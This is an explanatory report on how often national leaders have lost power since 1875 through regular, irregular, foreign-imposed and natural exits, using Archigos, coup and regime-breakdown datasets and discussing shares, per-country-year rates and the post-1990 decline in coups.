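# How national leaders have lost power since 1875: the frequency of regular, irregular and foreign-imposed exits

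## What do the data on leader exits record, and how is a frequency calculated?

Most national leaders leave office under their country's own rules, because they lose an election, reach a term limit or retire. Soldiers, rebels or crowds force others out, foreign armies depose a few, and some leaders die in office or become too ill to govern. Political scientists have classified almost every such departure since 1875. Their data are a natural starting point for estimating how often people seize power against the rules, and whether this has become less common. Forecasters can also use the data, for example when estimating how likely someone is to take over a state with the help of artificial intelligence. These estimates depend on what the scholars counted and what one divides the count by.

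### Archigos and its coverage

The standard dataset is Archigos. In *Introducing Archigos* (2009), Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza presented it as a correction of earlier lists of leaders, which sometimes showed two people ruling the same country at once and left gaps between rulers. They worked from printed encyclopedias of heads of state, Keesing's (a long-running digest of world news), two online lists of rulers and, for the years before 1900, digitised newspapers. They explain their contested decisions in a file of case descriptions, which has grown to almost 900 pages, according to the University of Rochester's *Archigos. A Data Base on Leaders 1875*.

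The data list one "effective leader" at a time for every independent state, meaning the person who actually held power, whatever their title. This is normally the prime minister in a parliamentary system, the president in a presidential or mixed system, and the party chairman in a communist state. Exceptions include strongmen such as Rafael Trujillo, who ran the Dominican Republic from 1938 to 1942 without being president.

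Each entry in the data is a leader spell, one unbroken period in office by one leader, so a politician who loses power and later regains it appears twice. The 2009 article describes 3,025 spells in 188 countries between 1875 and 2004. Version 4.1 extends the coverage to 31 December 2015. It contains 3,409 spells, according to *Archigos* (2023), part of the manual for peacesciencer, a software package that conflict researchers use.

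Version 4.1 of Archigos seems to be the latest, as it is the newest that the University of Rochester offers. It therefore omits everything after 2015, including the run of African coups that began in 2020. Other datasets partly fill this gap. The Political Leaders' Affiliation Database, now in version 7.0, follows the effective leaders of 177 countries from 1989 to 2023 and adds details such as birthplace and ethnicity. Curtis Bell's REIGN, *The Rulers, Elections, and Irregular Governance Dataset (Regime data)*, has a record for every leader and month from January 1950 to August 2021, when collection stopped. *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of leaders that starts in 1789 and reuses the Archigos exit codes. *Introducing Regular Turnover Details, 1960–2015* (Licht, 2022) adds detail on legal exits, about which Archigos records little. A figure "since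 1875" that comes from Archigos ends in 2004 or 2015, and extending it through the last decade requires a second dataset with somewhat different rules.

### Four kinds of exit

A regular exit is a loss of office under the country's prevailing rules and conventions. For example, the Dutch prime minister Wim Kok resigned in 2002 over Dutch responsibility in the Srebrenica massacre. His exit was regular because, although he was under pressure, nobody broke the rules to remove him.

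In an irregular exit, domestic actors remove the leader in violation of those rules, usually through a coup, revolt, rebellion or assassination. The Shah of Iran lost power this way in the 1979 revolution. An exit is foreign-imposed when another state removes the leader directly. In December 1989, American troops invaded Panama and deposed Manuel Noriega, who ruled the country as commander of its armed forces.

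The last kind covers natural death, retirement because of ill health, and suicide. It includes Francisco Franco, who governed Spain until he died in 1975.

Goemans and colleagues count every assassination as an irregular exit, without guessing at the killer's motive, and code how a leader leaves separately from how the successor arrives. The murder of John F. Kennedy in 1963 is therefore an irregular exit followed by a regular entry, since the vice-president took over as the constitution prescribes. Irregular exits include cases like this one, in which nobody seized power, so when Goemans and colleagues wanted to find changes of regime in autocracies, they looked only for irregular exits followed by an irregular entry within twelve months.

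The boundary between irregular and foreign-imposed exits affects the totals even more. Archigos lists the overthrows of Chilean President Salvador Allende in 1973 and Iranian Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadeq in 1953 as irregular exits, because domestic forces carried out both coups. Many people think of both as American operations, with British help in Mossadeq's case, but planning, paying for or encouraging a coup does not make an exit foreign-imposed. A foreign state must remove the leader itself, "for example through invasion or kidnapping", in the words of the Archigos codebook that Chatterton and colleagues reprint.

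Drawing the line there is practical because an invasion is public, whereas a foreign intelligence service's part in a coup may stay secret for decades and disputed for longer. But the choice affects the foreign-imposed total far more than the irregular total, because the 2009 article has only 72 foreign-imposed exits against 577 irregular ones. For exits after 1918, it also marks the cases in which domestic actors had foreign support: 11 removals by rebels, 4 by the military, 3 by popular protest and 3 by other members of the government. Counting these 21 as foreign-imposed would raise that total by 29 percent and lower the irregular total by less than 4 percent, so a claim that foreign powers now depose fewer leaders, or more, can depend on this rule. Even 21 is probably too few, since it leaves out everything before 1919, and many historians of the Cold War would find it hard to believe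 that there were only four foreign-backed military coups in 86 years.

### Share of exits and rate per country-year

With the events defined, there are two common ways to turn a count into a frequency:

- share of exits = exits of one kind ÷ all exits in the period
- rate per country-year = exits of one kind ÷ (number of countries × number of years observed)

Ten countries over five years give 50 country-years. If the number of countries changes during the period, the total is the sum of the number of countries that existed in each year.

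The share is the chance that a leader who left office did so in a certain way. The rate is roughly the chance that a given country will see such a departure in a given year. The two don't always rise and fall together, as an invented example shows.

A hypothetical world has 100 countries, 30 of them democracies and 70 dictatorships. In the first decade, each democracy changes its leader every five years, always by the rules, which makes 60 regular exits. The dictatorships have 20 irregular exits, and another 20 of their rulers retire or die. In the second decade, the democracies change leaders every two and a half years, while the number of exits of each kind in the dictatorships stays the same.

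| | First decade | Second decade |
|---|---|---|
| Country-years | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Regular exits in democracies | 60 | 120 |
| Retirements and natural deaths in dictatorships | 20 | 20 |
| Irregular exits, all in dictatorships | 20 | 20 |
| All exits | 100 | 160 |
| Irregular share of exits | 20% | 12.5% |
| Irregular exits per 100 country-years | 2 | 2 |

The irregular share of exits drops by more than a third, although every dictator is in as much danger as before. It drops only because voters or parliamentary parties in other countries replaced their prime ministers more often. The lower share therefore doesn't show that coups have become less common.

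Leaders' time in office varies enough for the choice of denominator to matter. Goemans and colleagues report a median of 729 days, or about two years, and a mean of more than four years. The shortest-lived 5 percent of leaders lasted less than three weeks, and the longest-lived 5 percent lasted more than 16 years. Over 16 years, a country that changes leaders every year adds 16 exits to the denominator of the share, while an autocracy with a single leader adds one. Each country adds 16 country-years, so the two count equally when the frequency is calculated per country-year.

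Because the rate averages over all countries, it falls when dictatorships turn into democracies, even if the remaining dictators are no safer. A rate for dictatorships alone avoids this problem, but it requires agreement on which countries were dictatorships in which years.

peacesciencer's *Archigos Yearly Leader Turnover* (2025) has 14,707 rows, one for each country and year, and marks only whether each year had an irregular change of leader. A year with two coups therefore gets the same single mark as a year with one. Dividing the marks by the rows gives the fraction of country-years with at least one irregular change, which is a little lower than the number of irregular exits per country-year. The two figures are the same for most countries but differ for Haiti, which went through two presidents in 1915 alone, at the end of a run since 1908 in which eight presidents in succession suffered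 exile, prison or a violent death.

### More countries, more exits

Raw counts of exits are the least reliable guide to change over time because the number of independent states has grown so much. The United Nations had 51 founding members in 1945 and has 193 today. Membership is only a rough guide to the number of states, since the founders did not include the defeated powers or several neutral countries, but the number has clearly grown. Most of the increase came from the end of the European empires and, later, of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia.

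If the risk stayed constant at 2 irregular exits per 100 country-years, a world of 50 states would have 10 irregular exits in a decade and a world of 190 states would have 38. The count would be nearly four times as high, although no government had become more fragile. Conversely, if the count stays level while the number of states doubles, the rate has halved.

Archigos includes exits and country-years only for independent states, so it counts a colonial power's removal of a local ruler only if the territory was on the list of independent states at the time. Chatterton and colleagues also have categories for colonies, provinces and even cities. The narrower list seems right for studying seizures of sovereign states, but it means that the countries observed in 1900 differ from those observed in 1970 in kind as well as number. Many of the later entrants were new states with untested institutions,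 so a change in the worldwide rate may partly reflect their arrival.

### From a frequency to a forecast

A forecaster using these figures first chooses a reference class, the set of past cases that seem comparable to the present one. The base rate is how often the event happened in that set, and the forecaster then adjusts it for whatever is special about the present case. The choice of class can matter more than any later adjustment. Goemans and colleagues found that leaders who came to power irregularly were over three times as likely as others to lose it irregularly. The average rate of irregular exit for all leaders would therefore be too low a starting point for a general who recently seized power, and too high for a newly elected prime minister of Denmark.

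Every base rate from this record is also limited because a leader who has not left office has no exit to count. When the 2009 version of the data closed, 169 leaders were still in power, and including them changes the percentages slightly. Irregular exits make up 19.1 percent of all 3,025 spells, as in the published table, but 20.2 percent of the spells that had ended. The rate per country-year is less affected because its denominator includes those leaders' years in office.

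Neither measure counts failed attempts. According to *Panama*, a page of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a faction of Panama's own forces attacked the military headquarters in Panama City on 16 March 1988. Noriega survived, so the attack added nothing to the count of exits. A self-coup, in which a ruler cancels elections and stays on illegally, is not counted as an exit either. If that ruler dies of natural causes thirty years later, still in office, the dataset will record only a natural death.

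## How often has each kind of exit occurred since 1875?

From 1875 to 2004, a little over two-thirds of leaders' exits from office followed the rules, and one in five were irregular. The totals come from a 2009 article by Goemans and colleagues, which lists 3,025 leader spells. In 169 of these the leader was still in power when the data ended, and in three the manner of exit is unknown, which leaves 2,853 exits of known type.

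| Kind of exit | Number | Share of exits | Exits per 100 country-years (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1,955 | 68.5% | 15.5 |
| Irregular | 577 | 20.2% | 4.6 |
| Natural death, ill health or suicide | 249 | 8.7% | 2.0 |
| Foreign-imposed | 72 | 2.5% | 0.6 |
| All | 2,853 | 100% | 22.6 |

Irregular exits outnumber foreign-imposed ones eight to one. Death and illness ended 249 spells in office, more than three times as many as foreign states did. These were 184 natural deaths, 60 retirements because of ill health and 5 suicides.

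Even if all three unknown cases were irregular, the irregular share would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The 169 unfinished spells are a bigger gap, because long spells are more likely than short ones to be in progress on any given closing date. For example, Hosni Mubarak of Egypt and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya had each ruled for more than twenty years by the end of 2004, and both lost power in 2011.

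Goemans and colleagues also count how leaders came to power. Of the 3,025 spells, 2,433 began under the rules, 549 began irregularly and 41 began when a foreign state installed the leader (two are unknown). The 549 irregular entries are probably a better count of successful seizures of power than the 577 irregular exits, which include murdered leaders whose lawful deputies took over. The difference is larger for foreign states, which removed 72 leaders but installed only 41. This may be partly because some conquered countries stopped being independent and so had no next leader to list.

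### The rate per country-year

The rates in the table follow from one more figure in the 2009 article, the mean length of a spell, which is 1,523.24 days:

- 3,025 spells × 1,523.24 days ≈ 4.61 million days in office
- 4.61 million days ÷ 365.25 ≈ 12,600 leader-years
- 577 irregular exits ÷ 12,600 leader-years ≈ 4.6 per 100

Archigos lists one leader at a time for each country, so a leader-year is almost the same as a country-year. Small errors remain because the mean may include time that the earliest leaders spent in office before 1875, and the total leaves out any period when a country had no leader.

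The yearly file described earlier, peacesciencer's *archigossums* (2025), provides a check. It has 14,707 country-years but runs to 2015, while the 577 exits stop in 2004. With between 170 and 190 independent states a year, the extra 11 years account for about 1,900 to 2,100 of the rows. Dividing 577 by the remaining rows gives a rate of 4.5 or 4.6 per 100; including the extra years would lower it to 3.9. The file also has a few rows from before 1875, because its code starts in 1870, but too few to change the rate much. An estimate of 4 to 5 percent a year seems safe for the whole period.

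The yearly file's "irregular" column is a misleading source for the number of irregular exits. The code that builds the file, peacesciencer's *data-raw/archigossums.R* (2025), marks a year as irregular if the leader changed during that year and any leader who served in it left office irregularly, even if that happened in a later year. The United States therefore gets a mark for 1963, when John F. Kennedy was assassinated, and another for 1961, when he lawfully succeeded Dwight Eisenhower. Many rulers who fell irregularly had taken office by the rules in an earlier year, and each of them can add a false mark. Dividing the marks by the number of rows therefore probably overstates the frequency of irregular change, even though two coups in one year share a single mark.

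Irregular exits occurred at a rate of 4.6 per 100 country-years, or about one for every 22 years that a country exists. Foreign-imposed exits occurred about once every 175 country-years. At the first rate, a world of 190 states would see almost nine irregular exits a year, but the rate is an average over 130 years and doesn't show whether these exits became more or less common during that time. If every country faced the same risk every year, each would have about a 37 percent chance of at least one irregular exit in a decade.

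### A few countries account for many of the removals

The risk of forcible removal varies by country. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Chiozza and Goemans, who helped create Archigos, counted 495 forcible removals (irregular and foreign-imposed exits combined) from 1919 to 2003. Ecuador had 19 and Bolivia had 17, the two highest totals. If the removals had been spread evenly across the 188 countries in Archigos, each would have had fewer than three.

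Over those 85 years, Ecuador lost a leader by force about once every four and a half years (22 per 100 country-years) and Bolivia about once every five (20 per 100). The world rate for the two kinds of exit together, calculated from the 1875–2004 totals, is about 5 per 100, so both countries had roughly four times the average.

Haiti is another extreme case. Goemans and colleagues report that 64 percent of its former leaders suffered exile, prison or death after leaving office, compared with about 25 percent of leaders worldwide. They suggest that people still seek the presidency because staying out of office may be no safer, since whoever rules may persecute rivals anyway, and because the job at least offers a chance to get rich. If they are right, harsh punishment of fallen rulers does little to deter others from seeking power, and might even encourage them.

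Removals also cluster in time. As the previous section noted, leaders who take power irregularly are much more likely to lose it irregularly. Preliminary analyses by Goemans and colleagues suggest that this effect is usually strong at first and fades the longer the leader stays in office. A country that has just had a coup is therefore at unusual risk of another, but if decades pass without one, its risk may be similar to that of its neighbours.

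Because of this unevenness, the world average can misstate the risk in any single country. In an invented example, a fifth of countries have 16 irregular exits per 100 years and the rest have 1.7, so the average is still about 4.6. The chance of at least one irregular exit in a decade is about 80 percent in the unstable countries and 16 percent in the others. Averaged over all countries, it is about 28 percent, compared with 37 percent if every country had the same risk, because many of the exits are repeats in the same countries.

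### Soldiers carry out most of the removals

Chiozza and Goemans counted 495 forcible removals, of which the country's own military carried out 262 (53 percent) without foreign support. Rebels were responsible for the next largest number, followed by other government officials, popular protest and lone assassins. The 2009 article gives a similar breakdown for 501 removals after 1918, and also separates cases with foreign support from those without. It does not yet classify the 148 leaders who lost power by force before 1919.

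| Who removed the leader, 1919–2004 | With foreign support | Without | Total | Share of the 501 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 4 | 256 | 260 | 52% |
| Rebels | 11 | 43 | 54 | 11% |
| Another state, by force or threat | – | – | 45 | 9% |
| Other government actors | 3 | 39 | 42 | 8% |
| Rivals in a power struggle within the military | – | – | 32 | 6% |
| Popular protest | 3 | 28 | 31 | 6% |
| Lone assassin | – | – | 24 | 5% |
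| Other | – | – | 13 | 3% |

The row for power struggles covers cases in which one officer pushed out another but the junta or military council stayed in place. Some lists of coups might leave these cases out because the regime did not change, but they count as coups if the term means the illegal removal of a sitting leader by soldiers or officials.

Foreign actors carried out 5 of the 13 "other" removals and all 45 removals by force or threat, which leaves 451 by domestic actors. Soldiers and officials account for 334 of these, or 74 percent, if power struggles are included, and 67 percent if they are not. Rebels, crowds and lone assassins make up 24 percent. So leaders removed irregularly since 1919 have typically lost power to people inside the state who already had weapons, troops or an office to use against them.

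The 2009 article lists foreign support for one in five removals by rebels, but for fewer than one in fifty by the military. Rebels usually have to find arms, money and a safe place to train, all of which a neighbouring government can supply, whereas soldiers already have most of what they need. Some of the difference may be due to secret support that was never recorded, though, since a conversation between an ambassador and a general is much easier to hide than a rebel camp across the border.

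### Assassinations and other violent deaths

The count of 24 leaders killed by lone assassins is incomplete because it starts in 1919 and excludes leaders whom soldiers or rebels killed while taking over. *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, lists 298 reported attempts on national leaders' lives between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader.

The 59 assassinations amount to about one every 2.2 years worldwide, or one every 210 country-years. If Archigos includes all 59, they make up about a tenth of its irregular exits. For each leader who died, about four survived an attempt. Counting failed attempts, someone has tried to kill a given country's leader about once every 42 years on average. The true frequency of attempts must be higher, because governments can keep foiled plots secret.

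Leaders who lose power irregularly also face danger afterwards. Goemans and colleagues know what happened to 567 of them in the year after they lost office:

- 241 went into exile (43 percent)
- 114 died at someone else's hands (20 percent)
- 110 escaped punishment (19 percent)
- 102 went to prison (18 percent)

The 114 deaths are almost twice the number of assassinations, so many of the dead were presumably rulers who died in the fighting or were executed by their successors. Among leaders who left office according to the rules, 93 percent received no punishment.

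Foreign states have removed 72 leaders. Of these, 39 went into exile, 16 went to prison, 16 went unpunished, and one died violently within a year. Exile and prison are about as common after a foreign removal as after a domestic one, but killing is much rarer.

### How much do the totals depend on coding?

The largest uncertainty is how much foreign involvement makes a removal count as foreign. Chiozza and Goemans find 44 foreign removals among their 495 cases if only direct force by another state counts, and 93 if any foreign support does. The broader definition raises the foreign share from 9 to 19 percent and lowers the domestic total by 11 percent, from 451 to 402.

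Applying the wider rule to the figures since 1875 would reclassify 49 irregular exits in the first table as foreign-imposed. Foreign-imposed exits would rise from 72 to 121, and irregular ones would fall from 577 to 528. The irregular rate would fall from 4.6 to 4.2 per 100 country-years, and the foreign-imposed rate would rise from 0.6 to 1.0. These numbers are rough because they combine two versions of the data and add no foreign-backed removals from before 1919. They still suggest that the irregular rate is fairly robust, since the choice of rule changes it much less in proportion than the foreign-imposed rate. The military has the leading role under either rule, because soldiers without foreign support carried out 262 of the 495 removals.

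The book and the article differ in how many removals they attribute to each kind of perpetrator. The article has 21 removals by domestic actors with foreign support, against 49 in the book, although the article covers one more year. The book also has more removals by the military alone (262 against 256) despite having fewer removals in total. A shorter period cannot add cases, so Chiozza and Goemans must have reclassified some, and the two works also have different residual categories. The Archigos rules that Chatterton and colleagues reprint define the broad kinds of exit but not how to sort removals by perpetrator, so they do not explain which cases moved or why.

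Goemans and colleagues list the president instead of the prime minister in mixed systems such as those of Finland, France and Portugal, because presidents there typically control foreign policy. Most French presidents have had several prime ministers, so counting prime ministers instead would add many regular exits. This would slightly lower the share of exits that are irregular, but would not change the rate of irregular exits.

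Other datasets can use the same labels for different events. Chatterton and colleagues adopt the Archigos exit codes but divide irregular exits further, with separate codes for leaders who were deposed by domestic actors, died by assassination or forced suicide, or died in battle. Battle deaths include those in foreign wars, so a ruler who dies fighting an invading army counts as an irregular exit even though another state caused the death.

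The newer collection also has a code for leaders who move to another type of office by irregular means. It starts a new entry whenever a leader's type of office changes, even if the same person goes on ruling. A president who illegally became king would thus have an irregular exit as president without losing power. A count of every irregular exit in the collection could therefore include rulers who had just made themselves more powerful.

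## Did irregular exits become rarer after 1945?

Irregular exits became much rarer after about 1990, but there was no comparable fall in 1945. The rate per country-year was probably a little lower in the decades after the Second World War than before it, though errors in the estimates could account for the difference. The number of irregular exits per year rose after the war, and their share of all exits did not fall until the 1990s.

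The main publications on Archigos give totals for long periods without breaking them down by era. The figures for each era below are therefore estimates, calculated by subtracting one period's published totals from another's.

### Before and after 1919

The first comparison uses *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008), an earlier paper by one of the dataset's creators. It covers 1,974 exits by leaders in 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. Of these, 1,319 followed the rules, 177 were due to death or illness, and 478 (24 percent) were by force. Foreign troops carried out 43 of the forcible removals.

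The 478 removals probably include the 43 by foreign forces, though the paper is ambiguous. One passage attributes 477 removals to domestic forces and then lists the foreign ones, which could mean a total of 520. But the sample has 2,130 leaders, so that total would leave only 114 in office at the end of 2003, too few for 164 countries. A total of 478 would leave 156, which is much more plausible.

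Subtracting these figures from the 1875–2004 totals gives an estimate for the years before 1919:

- Irregular and foreign-imposed exits, 1875–2004: 577 + 72 = 649
- Of these, after 1918: 501, which leaves 148 before 1919
- All exits, 1875–2004: 2,853
- Of these, after 1918: about 1,974, which leaves 879 before 1919
- Share of exits by force before 1919: 148 ÷ 879 ≈ 17 percent

The figure of 148 is reliable, since Goemans and colleagues give the same number in a footnote. The 879 is too high because the 2008 paper leaves out 2004 and 24 countries that the full dataset covers, and the subtraction wrongly counts the missing exits as having happened before 1919. At the average rate, 2004 would account for about 40 of these exits, and the 24 countries could easily account for another 160 if most of them existed for a few decades after 1918. Moving these 200 exits to the later period raises the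 earlier share to 22 percent and makes the later share 23 percent.

Forcible removals made up between 17 and 22 percent of exits before 1919 and between 23 and 25 percent afterwards, so the share either stayed level or rose.

Forcible removals per country-year fell after 1918, even though they made up a larger share of all exits. About 50 states were independent in a typical year between 1875 and 1918, when European empires ruled most of Africa and much of Asia. Over 44 years, that makes roughly 2,200 country-years, with 6.7 forcible removals per 100. After 1918, the rate was about 4.8 per 100. The share rose because exits of all kinds fell by a larger proportion, from at least 31 per 100 country-years to about 20.

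### Before and after 1945

Zhu's (2024) University of Essex doctoral thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, uses Archigos data that include 371 irregular exits among 1,780 leaders from 1945 to 2015, or 21 percent. The irregular share for the whole period from 1875 to 2004 is 20 percent, so the postwar decades as a whole look typical. If the 1,780 include leaders still in office at the end of 2015, the irregular share of completed spells in office is higher, at about 23 percent.

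The thesis is inconsistent, however, because its introduction puts the number of irregular exits in the same years at about 145. That figure cannot be right, because Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* lists 227 successful coups in a shorter period, and a successful coup is normally an irregular exit. It would also mean that more than 300 of the 451 removals by domestic actors since 1919 happened before 1945, or about 12 a year in a world of roughly 65 independent states. The larger number fits the other evidence much better.

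With 371 as the postwar total, it is possible to estimate irregular exits for four periods, leaving out foreign-imposed ones:

- **1875–1918:** Of the 577 irregular exits to 2004, 451 happened after 1918, which leaves 126.
- **1991–2015:** Successful coups probably ran at 1.5 to 2.5 a year, judging by the coup data below. Rebels, crowds and lone assassins have carried out about a quarter of irregular removals since 1919, which adds about 1.3 a year if their pace was steady. Over 25 years, the total is between 70 and 95.
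- **1945–1990:** Subtracting about 80 from the 371 leaves about 290.
- **1919–1944:** About 340 of the 451 removals after 1918 belong to 1945–2004, which leaves about 110.

The country-years are also estimates, based on an assumed 50 independent states in a typical year before 1919, 65 from 1919 to 1944, and 180 after 1990. The estimate for 1945 to 1990, about 6,300, is the remainder of the 14,707 country-years in the yearly file described earlier.

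| Period | Irregular exits | Per year | Per 100 country-years | Share of exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1875–1918 | 126 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 14–19% |
| 1919–1944 | about 110 | 4.2 | 6.5 | about 25%, 1919–1990 |
| 1945–1990 | about 290 | 6.3 | 4.6 | about 25%, 1919–1990 |
| 1991–2015 | about 80 | 3.2 | 1.8 | about 9% |

Calculating the share of irregular exits in the later periods requires a count of all exits, which can be estimated from Archigos. The version in peacesciencer, which runs to 2015, has 384 more leader spells than the 2009 article, or about 35 new leaders a year. Almost every new leader replaces someone, so there were also about 35 exits a year, or roughly 875 in the 25 years after 1990. The 80 irregular exits in those years were therefore about 9 percent of the total. The published totals do not allow a separate share for 1919–1944, but the share for 1945–1990 must have been above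 21 percent, because Zhu's average of 21 percent includes the years after 1990, when the share was far smaller.

The fall in the rate around 1945, from 6.5 to 4.6, is sensitive to errors in the estimates. If there were 75 independent states between the wars instead of 65, the earlier rate would be 5.6, which would remove about half of the fall. The estimate of 110 exits could also be wrong by 10 or 20 in either direction. Errors of this size can't explain the fall after 1990. Even if there were 120 irregular exits between 1991 and 2015, 50% more than in the table, the rate would still have dropped from 4.0 to 2.7.

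### Coups since 1950

Coups are the most common kind of irregular exit, and the data on their timing are better. Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet hardliners who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in August 1991 failed by this standard.

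To build their list of coup attempts, Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets and checked doubtful cases against newspapers and other historical sources. They rejected more than 800 candidate events, many of which were rumoured plots, rebel offensives or duplicates they could not match to a date, and then removed 52 self-coups. The final list has 457 attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7 percent) succeeded.

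The article graphs the trend as a five-year moving average and gives no table by decade. Coup attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Successful coups also declined over the whole period. The article gives enough numbers to show how far they fell relative to the number of states, using United Nations membership as a rough count of states.

| Period | Successful coups a year | UN members | Successes per 100 members a year |
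|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 12 | 113 | 10.6 |
| 1966 | 12 | 122 | 9.8 |
| Mid- to late 1970s | 3–9 | about 148 | 2–6 |
| 2003–2010 | 1.5 | about 192 | 0.8 |

Coups were exceptionally frequent in 1963 and 1966, so comparing those years with recent ones exaggerates the decline. The 1950–2002 average is a fairer baseline, at about 8.3 coup attempts and 4.1 successes a year. From 2003 to 2010, the average was 2.3 attempts and 1.5 successes a year. Elsewhere in the article, Powell and Thyne put the last decade's total at almost three dozen coups, which would mean three or four attempts a year, still less than half the earlier average.

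Successful coups became rarer because there were fewer attempts. The success rate peaked around 1970 and 1980, fell until about 2000, and then rose. From 2003 to the end of the data, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded, or 67 percent. With so few cases the rise may be chance, but it gives no support to the idea that governments had become better at defeating coups in progress.

Missing cases could distort the trend, since a failed coup in a small country in the 1950s might never have reached a Western newspaper. Powell and Thyne could not verify some of the events in earlier datasets, but they found no statistically significant pattern in those events by region or year. If they missed more attempts in the early decades than in the later ones, the true decline was steeper than they report. Successful coups are less of a problem because a change of ruler is hard to overlook.

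### Regime breakdowns since 1789

A series that begins in 1950 starts shortly before the peak, so almost any later trend will look like a decline. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) uses a dataset that starts in 1789 and covers more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and territories through 2016. It defines a regime as the formal and informal rules that are essential for choosing leaders and keeping them in power.

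The data show when each regime ended and sort the endings into 14 kinds, including military coups, uprisings, civil war, defeat by another state and government-led reforms. Coups, including those by civilians, were the most common kind.

Djuve and colleagues count regime changes rather than leaders' exits. An election that replaces one party with another leaves the regime intact, while a self-coup ends a regime although the leader stays. They also set a low threshold for change. They divide Iran's history from 1925 to 1979 into three regimes, with breaks at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953, whereas another well-known dataset treats the whole period as one regime. In the country-years that both datasets cover, theirs has 925 regimes and the other has 487.

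They found that breakdowns came in waves:

- In 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, about 20 percent of the world's regimes broke down.
- Between 1880 and the First World War, the figure was between 1 and 5 percent a year.
- It rose to almost 20 percent in the years directly after each world war.
- Since 1995, relatively few regimes have broken down.

Coups were frequent in the 1840s and 1850s, in the 1930s, and again in the 1960s and 1970s, but less so around 1800 and 1900. They declined rapidly after the 1970s, but uprisings became more common in the decade before 2016, returning almost to their peak levels of around 1848 and the 1920s.

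In the long series, 1945 looks like an especially poor dividing line. Many regimes collapsed at the end of the war, and coups became more frequent over the next two decades. Djuve and colleagues also used a statistical method that divides history into periods of frequent and infrequent change. The period of frequent change ran from the start of the First World War until a few years after the Cold War.

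The calm period that Djuve and colleagues find before 1914 seems to conflict with the Archigos estimate of 6.7 forcible removals per 100 country-years. Much of the difference comes from the denominator. Archigos covers only independent states, while Djuve and colleagues also include colonies and semi-autonomous territories, many of which went decades without a breakdown. The period was therefore much less peaceful for the average independent state than for the average territory. If Djuve and colleagues observed about 90 regimes in a typical year, a rate of 1 to 5 percent would mean between one and five breakdowns a year. Archigos records 148 forcible removals in 44 years, or 3.4 a year, which is within that range.

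The early data also have gaps. When Djuve and colleagues asked a second researcher to code Bolivia independently, that researcher missed two coups in the 1930s that the first had found in a single source. Similar omissions are more likely for small countries in the nineteenth century, so some of the low early counts of irregular exits may only reflect a lack of records, which makes low counts less reliable than high ones.

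### How decolonisation affected the trend

The coup wave of the 1960s and 1970s coincided with the end of the European empires, which added dozens of states to the data within about twenty years. Irregular exits rose by half, from about 4.2 a year in 1919–1944 to 6.3 a year in 1945–1990, while the average number of independent states roughly doubled. The larger number of countries is therefore enough to explain the rise.

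The new states also differed from the old ones. All but a few African countries became independent after 1950. Powell and Thyne record 169 coup attempts in Africa, 37 percent of the world total, and 87 of these attempts succeeded. NewsDay's *How African presidents leave power*, a preliminary count of 333 selected exits of African leaders between 1954 and 2025, attributes 112, or about a third, to military coups.

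Including Africa raises the estimated world rate of successful coups by about a fifth, which is substantial, but coups were also common elsewhere. About 50 African states, independent for an average of 48 years by 2010, make 2,400 country-years. They had 87 successful coups, or 3.6 per 100 country-years. The rest of the world had 140 in roughly 6,900 country-years, or 2.0 per 100. The rate for the whole world was 2.4.

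The Americas had 145 coup attempts, of which 70 succeeded. Most countries there had been independent since the nineteenth century. Zhu counts 23 coups in Bolivia between 1950 and 1984 and 20 in Argentina over a similar period.

*Political Instability at a Glance* (2015), a blog post that plots Archigos exits alongside coups and wars for each country since 1946, suggests that new states are so vulnerable partly because powerful groups disagree after independence about who belongs to the state and who may rule it. Latin American countries fought many of these conflicts in the nineteenth century, after Spanish rule ended. African countries went through them in the decades after 1960, often with the involvement of the superpowers. In time, some states settle on rules for transferring power that all the main groups accept, while others end up with a dictator strong enough to deter challengers,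 or collapse into civil war.

Argentina does not fit this account well. The same post dates its long period of instability, which lasted until the mid-1980s, from the overthrow of President Hipólito Yrigoyen in 1930. By then Argentina was relatively rich and had been independent for more than a century, and a long series of its leaders had left office by the rules. A state can therefore lose a settled way of transferring power to coups, even long after independence.

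If new states become safer as they age, some of the later decline is a delayed effect of decolonisation. The high rate of the 1960s and 1970s would be partly a temporary result of so many countries being young at once, and so a poor guide to the risk now that most states are at least fifty years old. The published totals cannot be used to test this because they do not give irregular exits by the age of the state. A proper test would follow the same countries over time and compare, for example, states that were independent in 1920 with those that became independent after 1945.

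The last large group of new states formed after 1990, when the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. UN membership grew from 159 in 1990 to 185 in 1994. If none of the new states had experienced an irregular exit, their arrival would have lowered the world rate by about 14 percent. The estimated rate fell by more than 60 percent, and the yearly number of irregular exits also dropped by about half. Adding countries cannot reduce the number of exits, so irregular exits must have become less common in the older states.

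Decolonisation affects the long series differently. Djuve and colleagues follow many territories both before and after independence, and treat a colony's transfer to self-rule as the end of one regime and the start of another. Even an orderly transfer therefore adds a regime breakdown to their data. Archigos adds the new country at independence but records no exit until its first leader leaves power.

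### When did the decline begin?

When the decline began depends on the measure. Successful coups became less frequent after the mid-1960s, although they increased again for a time in the 1970s. Coup attempts also peaked around the mid-1960s, and had another, smaller rise in the early 1990s. The estimates for all irregular exits are too coarse to identify a turning point between 1945 and 1990, but they show that the yearly number, the rate per country-year and the share of exits were all much lower after 1990 than in the decades before.

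Other researchers date the change similarly. The political scientists Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans describe a "pronounced decline in the number of coups since 1991", in a passage that the economist Chris Blattman quotes on his blog. Many explanations of the decline, discussed in the next section, also start with the last years of the Cold War. The date is approximate, since coups were already less common in the 1980s than in the 1960s, and Djuve and colleagues find that regime breakdowns were rare only from 1995 onward.

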